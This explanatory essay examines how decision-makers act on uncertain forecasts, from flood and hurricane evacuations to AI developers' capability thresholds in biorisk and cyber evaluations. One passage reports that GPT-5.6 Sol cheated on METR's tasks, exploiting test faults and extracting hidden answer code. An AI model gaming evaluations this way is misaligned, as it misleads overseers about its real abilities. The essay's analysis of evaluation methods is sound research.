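When the risk was low, managers were far more willing to act on the frequency wording than on the decimal. Wernstedt and colleagues suggest that the managers may have fixed on the zero in "0.1". But the two wordings, which the researchers treat as equivalent, differ slightly in meaning. In the frequency wording, 1 out of every 10 homes could suffer severe damage, while in the decimal wording there is a 0.1 probability that "homes" could, which might mean one chance in ten of losing most of the community. The expected damage is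 the same, but a manager could reasonably prepare differently for a certain loss of 100 homes than for a small chance of losing all 1,000. So the result shows that wording matters, but it doesn't prove that professionals misread decimals.

This may also be why the finding conflicts with the road-salting experiment, where percentages and frequencies led to equally good decisions. In that experiment, both wordings described the same event, and the probability was a familiar percentage, not a decimal. Wernstedt and colleagues also cite an experiment on wind forecasts in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies, so no format seems best for every task.

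The top row of the table is more troubling because managers who read that 1 home in 10 was at risk were about as willing to activate the plan as those who read that 9 in 10 were. Each manager saw only one version and had no second figure to compare it with.

A second question tested *framing*, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. A flood threatened 100 homes. Some managers chose between a plan that would certainly save 25 homes and a plan with a 25% chance of saving all of them, and 65% took the certain plan. Others chose between certainly losing 75 homes and a 75% chance of losing all 100. Only 9% of them took the certain plan, although the two plans were the same as before. With 500 homes, the figures were 67% and 11%. Both plans save the same number of homes on average, so it is reasonable to prefer either one, but it is a mistake to let the description determine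 the preference.

This could affect real orders. The cost-loss rule describes both options as losses, one a certain cost and the other a possible disaster. If managers respond to that choice as they did in the survey, they will tend to gamble that the disaster won't happen. LeClerc gives the same explanation for the students who didn't salt their roads.

But managers also have a strong reason to act. Wernstedt and colleagues asked some of them to imagine that they had prepared for a flood that never came, and others that they had ignored a forecast and the flood had come. In the first group, 18% were worried about their jobs, compared with 64% in the second. Students in a laboratory do not have this worry, so managers may well be more cautious at work than their answers about framing suggest.

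Of the managers, 18% said that a false alarm would make them less willing to act next time, but 48% expected this of a manager in another county. Wernstedt and colleagues suspect that the managers gave flattering answers about themselves, in which case the higher figure would be more realistic.

### A simulated hurricane

The experiment closest to a real evacuation was run by Noah Dormady of Ohio State University and his colleagues, with 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials and 227 students. Arenschield (2021), in *Higher numeracy skills led to better hurricane evacuation decisions by government officials*, describes how participants decided whether, when and whom to evacuate as advisories arrived for an approaching storm. The storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck near the Texas-Louisiana border in 2005, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Before the scenario,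 everyone took a test of *numeracy*, here meaning the ability to make decisions with probabilities and statistics.

Participants with high numeracy ordered evacuations about nine hours earlier than less numerate participants, who also evacuated tens of thousands more people than necessary. The amount of information had an even larger effect. Participants with the most complete forecasts, which included possible alternative tracks, gave residents between 16.6 and 22.8 more hours to leave.

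The evidence about information is stronger than the evidence about numeracy because the researchers assigned the information at random. They could not randomly assign numeracy, and more numerate officials may also have had better training or more experience with storms. Dormady blames a lack of training in probability and risk rather than a lack of mathematical ability, but the experiment did not test whether training would help.

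Like the flood-gate game, this experiment measured decisions by their outcomes. An official who evacuated an area that Rita missed counted as having over-evacuated, even if the forecast justified the order. The experiment also used only one storm, which came ashore, so earlier orders look better than they would over many storms, some of which turn away.

### Why probabilities sometimes discourage action

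The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether probabilities make people bolder or more cautious. In the flood-gate game, players took fewer precautions when they were given probabilities. In the road-salting experiment, people given probabilities took fewer precautions when frost was unlikely and more when it was likely. In the hurricane simulation, fuller information led to earlier orders.

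Much of the disagreement can be explained if people read a low probability as "it probably won't happen" and a high one as "it probably will", without weighing the costs. In the flood-gate game the threshold was 29%, so players who dismissed 10% and 13% chances were right. On the roads the threshold was 17%, so participants who dismissed a 20% chance were wrong. In the national survey it was 10% or 20%, and most people who dismissed a 20% chance were wrong or, at best, no better off. This habit therefore helps when the cost-loss ratio is high and does harm when it is low.

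Evacuation plans fall on the harmful side, since most of the survey's respondents would have ignored a chance as low as Lee County's 10%. This does not explain why more information led to earlier action in the hurricane simulation. But participants there saw the possible tracks of a dangerous storm, which may be harder to dismiss than a small number.

### Four formats for the same forecast

The wide forecast for the levee town (median 4.6 m, standard deviation 0.40 m) shows what each format leaves the user to work out.

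| Format | Message | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 4.6 m | the size of past errors, and their own costs |
| Range | 3.9 to 5.3 m | the share of outcomes it covers, and their own costs |
| Exceedance probability | 16% chance of passing 5.0 m | their own costs |
| Advice | evacuate | whether the adviser's costs match their own |

None of these studies compared all four formats, but together they support giving the exceedance probability rather than a single value. The probability improved decisions about the roads and probably about the flood gate. The evidence for ranges is weak, since they hardly changed answers in the national survey. In the experiments, advice alone helped little, even when it was perfect.

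But the probability has to refer to the user's own action level. On this forecast, a house that floods at 4.8 m has a 31% chance of flooding, not the 16% given for the levee top. Its owner could work that out from a range with a stated coverage, but not from the levee figure. A weather service can't publish a probability for every house, so ranges are still useful for people with unusual thresholds and some skill in statistics.

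Advice has the opposite problem, because it applies one cost-loss ratio to everyone and users cannot tell from the message whose costs the adviser used. LeClerc thinks this is one reason people ignored the computer aid. But advice is the only format that compares the probability with the costs for users, and hardly anyone in the experiments did this for themselves. The most sensible message is probably advice that also states the probability and the threshold, such as "evacuate: there is a 16% chance that the river will pass the levee, and we advise leaving above 10%". The road-salting results support adding the probability, but nobody there tested a message that also stated the threshold each time.

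### From salted roads to evacuations

It is risky to apply these results to an evacuation, because participants in the salting task saw the outcome after every night and could learn from it, while an official may order only one major evacuation in a career. LeClerc describes evidence that people tend to give a small probability too much weight when they read about it once, and too little after repeated experience in which the event rarely happens. Officials facing their first major storm could therefore make the opposite mistake from students who have completed many nights of the task.

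The probabilities in the salting task were also reliable, because LeClerc generated the temperatures from them. Officials cannot assume this, since the spread of a real outlook can be too narrow, as it probably was at Fargo in 2009. Trusting a probability more than a bare number leads to better decisions only if the probability is reliable.

Except in the hurricane simulation, participants also had to answer at once, whereas a county can wait for a better forecast. Participants paid for their own decisions, at least in tokens. In an evacuation, officials give the order but residents bear most of the burden of leaving, so residents make a second yes-or-no decision. LeClerc cites reports that 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, and that only a third of those interviewed in New York's lowest-lying zone left before Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

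Field evidence on false alarms is more encouraging than the laboratory results. A review of hurricane evacuations cited in the thesis suggests that most people who leave unnecessarily will leave again the next time. They may tolerate false alarms better than the students did because they understand why the storm turned away, or because they have more to lose than play money. If so, a county with a 10% trigger has less reason to worry about false alarms than the road-salting results imply.

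## A biological-risk trial and the release of Claude Opus 4, 2025

AI companies also have to turn uncertain results into yes-or-no decisions. A developer tests whether a new language model could help someone do serious harm, then releases the model, withholds it or adds safeguards. The action level here is a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model.

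A capability threshold is usually described in words, unlike a height on a river gauge. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was using one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use such weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers have converged on biological thresholds based on help to non-experts. It also describes an alternative, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm. That would be closer to the cost-loss rule, but developers would struggle to apply it because the estimates are very uncertain.

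Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, known as ASL-3, that a model at this threshold needs. The main ones are stronger protection against theft of the model and *classifiers*, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information. The classifiers also block some legitimate requests and moderately increase the computing required.

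### Rule-out and rule-in evaluations

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a real weapon, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, divides them into two types. Developers use a *rule-out evaluation* to show that a model is below a threshold. A dangerous model should pass it, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold. A model that passes may be dangerous, or may only be good at the test. Developers use a *rule-in evaluation* to show that a model is above the threshold. It has a higher pass mark and usually requires a trial with people, which makes it slower and more expensive.

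Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations, whose low pass marks lead to false alarms. Rule-in evaluations have high pass marks, which lead to misses, and a score between the two marks is inconclusive.

### The trial of May 2025

Anthropic's main biological trial measured *uplift*, or how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

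| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had concluded that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and that there would be significant additional risk at 5 or more. It did not describe the risk in between. Claude Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, yet Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic acted on a result in the range it had considered acceptable, whereas Lee County had waited after forecasts apparently met its written condition.

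The ratio depends on how the graders counted success. They gave partial credit, and every participant made at least one critical error. If they had counted only plans free of critical errors, both groups would have scored zero and the ratio would have been undefined.

The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's average. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would cause that change.

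### An approximate interval for the ratio

Anthropic did not define "±" or publish an interval for the ratio, but we can estimate one from the scores. Errors in a ratio multiply, so it is easier to work with the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

√[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²]

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without Claude, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard errors of those averages. Suppose that "± 13%" is the standard deviation of individual scores and that each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13 divided by √9, or 4.3 points. The formula gives 0.19, and 1.96 times that is 0.37. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^0.37, which is 1.44, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 3.6.

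The table repeats this arithmetic for two other possible meanings of "±". None of these intervals or probabilities are Anthropic's.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval | Chance that the true ratio is above 2.8 | Chance that it is above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people a group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | under 0.1% |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 1% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% | 11% |

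All three intervals include 2.8, but only the last includes 5. The last is also the least plausible, because it implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 39 points, which would require most participants to score close to 0 or close to 100. The chances in the table assume no knowledge of the ratio before the trial. A stricter calculation for such small groups would widen the intervals slightly.

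The meaning of "±" matters more for Claude Sonnet 4. If it is a standard deviation, Sonnet 4's interval is about 1.2 to 2.5, which excludes the 2.8 threshold and supports Anthropic's decision to release the model without ASL-3 safeguards. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the range is 0.95 to 3.0, and the trial alone could not rule out that Sonnet 4 reached the threshold either. The participants also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, although Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change its decision.

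These intervals cover only sampling error. Anthropic had derived its levels from an analysis of real threats. It then applied a similar level to written plans, which it described as a much weaker guide to what someone could do in practice. More participants would have narrowed the intervals but would not have shown how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

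Anthropic's wording in effect requires added safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. In statistical terms, the company compares the upper end of the interval with the action level, as the levee town should do with its gauge readings.

Oddly, a weak test is enough to trigger the rule. A trial with three people in each group could rule out very little. If the scores had stayed the same and "±" is a standard deviation, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.8. A company that finds the safeguards expensive therefore has a reason to run larger trials, which is probably good.

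Anthropic did not state how confident it had to be to rule a threshold out. For Claude Opus 4 this made little difference, because a chance of 29% to 43% is too high for almost any cautious standard. The cost-loss rule also supports using classifiers if they cost much less than the harm they might prevent. But the loss in that calculation is very uncertain, because a true ratio of 2.9, just above the 2.8 threshold, would mean only that the added risk was no longer clearly acceptable.

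The trial may have influenced the decision less than these figures suggest. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and to learn from using them. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them. This precaution, like moving iodine tablets towards a damaged reactor, could be reversed fairly easily.

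The safeguards did not cover all of Anthropic's systems at first. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a later disclosure that, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on the models. Anthropic had another model search the transcripts, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

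### Averages and best attempts

Anthropic reduced the other tests in the same card to single numbers in several different ways.

| Test | What Anthropic compared | Level | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long biology task 1 | best score in five attempts | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long biology task 2 | share solved at least once in five attempts | the same | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge | questions answered better than experts | more than 80% of 33 | 17 |
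| Creative biology | average score | none; earlier model scored 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Software problems | average solved over ten runs | more than half of 42 | 16.6 |
| Data-cleaning program | share of trials that succeeded | 20% | 33% |

On the two long tasks, a score between 50% and 80% meant that a model needed further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first, above the rule-in level, but Anthropic concluded only that the results on the two tasks had increased its concern. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the rule-in level, but they were also above the rule-out level, so neither was low enough to show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

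The published 72% for the second task also reflects the best of five attempts, so it is compatible with different success rates for a single attempt. If attempts are independent and every part of the task is equally hard, a single attempt succeeds only 22% of the time, far below the 50% level. If attempts always succeed on some parts and always fail on the rest, a single attempt succeeds 72% of the time.

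On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when the graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic argued that the average was the more faithful measure because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is a good reason, but it would also apply to the long tasks if an attacker could not recognise the best of five attempts. Using the best attempt on those tasks is defensible as a deliberately cautious estimate. Readers still need to know which kind of score each level was designed for, and the card doesn't explain this.

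As a further precaution, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version of the model had achieved during training. This maximum tends to rise as more versions are tested, just as the highest result from a plume model tends to rise with more runs.

Anthropic sometimes dropped a test after a model passed its rule-out level. Once both models had passed the data-cleaning task, for example, the company declared it "saturated" and no longer valid for ruling anything out. This reasoning is correct, since passing an easy test does not prove that a model is dangerous. But each dropped test leaves the company with less evidence of safety, so the final decision depends more on judgement.

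### Epoch AI's criticism

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI examined these tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They object that Anthropic did not explain where its levels of 2.8 and 5 came from or publish the grading scheme. They also point out that five times the control score of 25% is 125%. If 100% is the highest possible score, no model could have reached the level for significant additional risk.

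Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, may have the same defect. If it means a difference of 80 percentage points between the groups, the group with Claude would have had to score 105%. The actual difference was 38 points. If it means a score of 80%, a model could reach it with a ratio of only 3.2. A fixed ratio threshold works badly when the control group does well, because it becomes harder or even impossible to reach.

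Ho and Berg accept that companies can be justified in withholding some of this information, since a detailed grading scheme might help an attacker, but they doubt that this explains every omission. Publishing the range of possible scores, for example, seems harmless. They add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, so outside testers might deserve more trust. Anthropic had still published more than its competitors. It described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

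Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg found the precaution "largely justified". The tests did not provide strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but they did not rule it out. Their judgment seems right, even if the levels were badly chosen. A better-designed upper level would mainly have helped to decide when to do more than Anthropic did.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

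Written plans leave out equipment and hands-on skill, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to making a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which only eight people did fairly basic tasks. Participants with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did surprisingly well. By then Anthropic and the non-profit Sentinel Bio were co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

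*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appears to report that study. The same two organisations funded the research. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

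Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with it (5.2%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

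Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, although the analysis is less convincing than one chosen in advance.

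For one task, whether the result was statistically significant depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of p < 0.05 (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, which met the standard (p = 0.025). A regulator who looked only for a significant difference would have reached opposite conclusions from the two groups.

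Both intervals end at 2.62, below Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8, but the figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's trial compared average marks for a written plan, while Hong and colleagues compared the chances of success at laboratory tasks. Gains can also multiply across tasks. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues did not find gains multiplying like this in their statistical model. They estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

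The laboratory evidence suggests that the written trial overstated how much the models could help a novice in practice. That would support Anthropic's view that it was cautious to judge written plans against a level set for real-world results. But it does not make the safeguards of May 2025 a mistake, because the laboratory trial had not begun when Anthropic had to decide.

Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models are improving and users are becoming more skilled. Two in five participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have gained more. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the RAND research organisation, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, arguing that assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on hands-on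 skill being hard to acquire.

### Later decisions near a threshold

Anthropic had an even closer result in November 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial with participants who had doctoral-level expertise. The trial was for the next threshold up, which concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18, would be an important signal. The ratio was 1.97, and the average was 5.8 critical errors.

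This time Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it admitted that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. The ratio was 1.5% below its level, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4 had been about 10% below, but only the earlier result led to new safeguards. Anthropic had some grounds for treating the two results differently, since it regarded the new level as highly conservative and several other tests pointed to a lower risk. The safeguards for the higher threshold would presumably also have cost more. Still, Anthropic evidently did not apply the "cannot rule out" standard to every close result.

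The result also depended on the control group. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the same trial for Opus 4, and the controls scored higher as a result. Compared with the earlier controls, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4, above the level of 2, but that comparison would be unfair because it would count the benefit of two extra days as part of the model's effect. Still, it shows that the length of a trial can determine whether the result falls above or below a level.

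By 2026 Anthropic was using two newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated novel weapons as a separate threat in its February 2026 risk report. That June it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. It still added safeguards for both, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay published the same month.

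The essay argues that thresholds defined by a finished weapon bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed them. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but only has to point to one missing step to show that it hasn't. The essay proposes intermediate levels based on measurable results, such as how long people take to finish a task in a trial. A company whose model reached one of these levels would have to add safeguards or justify not doing so.

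The direction of the bias depends on which claim needs proof. Anthropic wanted proof that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, so missing evidence counted in favour of safeguards, whereas for CB-2 it counted towards a finding of "not crossed". Intermediate levels would make this less arbitrary, much as the readiness trigger in Bangladesh let agencies prepare before the main trigger released the budget. But someone would still have to choose the levels, and a measurable quantity does not guarantee a well-founded threshold, as Anthropic's unexplained figures of 2.8 and 5 show.

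Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for a later model, Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold. But they objected that the finding depended heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it. Replacing one or two of so few experts might change the finding, and nobody can calculate an interval for that uncertainty from a published score.

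SecureBio designed some of Anthropic's tests. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes biological capability as harder to observe and measure than the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the threshold for dangerous capability as less well defined in biology than in cyber.

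## Cyber tests and task-length estimates in 2026

A cyberattack is easier to test than a biological weapon, because researchers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. Each run either succeeds or fails, so no grader has to give partial credit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

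### Ten runs on one network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished 6 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

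Other sources give GPT-5.5 only 2 of 10. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take that count from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI and AISI don't seem to have disagreed, because AISI's own first results for the model were also 2 of 10, as The Decoder reported. AISI's count therefore rose by one between its two reports. The later report doesn't explain why, so AISI may have rescored a run or carried out new ones. The extra success hardly changes what the test can show:

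| Finished runs | Model | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5, first count | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview in April; GPT-5.5, later count | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 26% to 88% |

These intervals come directly from the binomial distribution, since the usual normal approximation is inaccurate with ten runs. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the success rate at which a model would finish three or more runs 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would finish three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

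The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview improved. If the two versions were equally good, and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence, because the April version could not finish it and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which includes progress made in failed runs. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, only slightly fewer than Mythos Preview's unsuccessful runs. The counts of completed runs, 0 and 3, don't show how close these averages are.

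All ten runs used the same network, so the intervals describe success on that network only. The network has no security staff defending it, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them. AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and more runs of the same simulation would not resolve that uncertainty.

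### When ten failures are not enough

Suppose a developer adds safeguards if a model finishes any of ten runs, which is in effect the lowest of the common thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of failing all ten runs, in which case the developer would not add safeguards.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | In 30 runs |
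|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

Even a 10% success rate can matter, because an attacker can try more than once. Someone who made ten independent attempts with this model would succeed at least once 65% of the time. Real attempts on one company would not be independent, because its staff might notice the first failure and close the gap, but an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob could move to the next.

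Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but ten runs without a success are too few to establish that. The exact 95% confidence interval extends to 31%, and AISI would have needed 72 runs without a success to bring its upper end below 5%.

More runs also make the any-success rule stricter. In 300 runs, a model with a success rate of just 1% would trigger it about 95% of the time, so Anterola and colleagues are right to want testers to fix the number of runs in advance. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. That is a sensible use of computing time for making an estimate, but the any-success rule would need recalculating if the number of runs could vary.

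The results also depend on the computing budget. AISI limited each run to 100 million *tokens*, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. A model that never finishes within the limit might finish with more tokens, and a well-funded attacker could use more.

### How METR estimates a task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reduces their performance to a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the model can manage. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

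METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

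GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. Repeating a task that a model always solves adds almost no information, so the six runs are less informative than they seem, and the precision of the horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks are near the model's limit.

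METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that were 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. It considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this collection. AISI's separate set of short cyber tasks has the same problem, with only six tasks of 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Those results show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it.

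### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from the same runs. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

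| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

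Each way of scoring the runs where Sol cheated depends on an assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting them as failures assumes Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for some of them. Leaving them out assumes the remaining runs are representative, although a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. That might be defensible for someone worried about hacking, since finding a fault in a test is a skill, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can do research.

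If a developer had set an action level of 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would probably be below it under the standard method, because 40 hours is the top of that method's interval. The best estimate is well above the level when cheating is left out, and more than six times the level when cheating counts as success. The published interval of 5 to 40 hours does not reflect these differences, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring method.

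The remedies also differ. About 80 runs on the simulated network would be enough to estimate a 30% success rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. To make the horizon estimate with cheating left out more precise, METR mostly needs more long tasks, which it would have to write and then time by paying experts for days of work. Neither remedy would settle how to score the cheating, since even a thousand more runs would only show more precisely how often Sol cheats. METR could instead repair the tasks and test again, and it notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

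METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still made a yes-or-no judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

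Relying on a trend is reasonable when the direct measurement fails, and a trend can be steadier than any single estimate. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An error that affects every model equally also leaves the doubling time unchanged, but cheating affects some models more than others. A trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both already substantially exceeded AISI's trend.

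METR also published no action level in hours for its judgement, so outsiders cannot tell which time horizon would have changed that judgement, or whether 270 hours would have been enough. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

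### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major decision concerned its Critical level for cybersecurity. As Anterola and colleagues quote the definition, a model with suitable tools reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

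On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). At this stage OpenAI was acting on uncertainty, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, about a month after the pause, it began releasing the model, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release first to a limited set of organisations, then to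 paying ChatGPT users and developers.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber skills benchmark. Because that is the maximum score, it doesn't show how far Astra's skills exceed what the benchmark requires. In a later internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its own choosing in 31.5% of attempts.

No score alone can establish that a model has reached the Critical level, because the definition doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well protected a "hardened" target must be. Someone at OpenAI had to judge that the evidence was enough. Both the evidence and that judgement therefore changed when OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a designation, and ExploitBench results alone could not have required the move.

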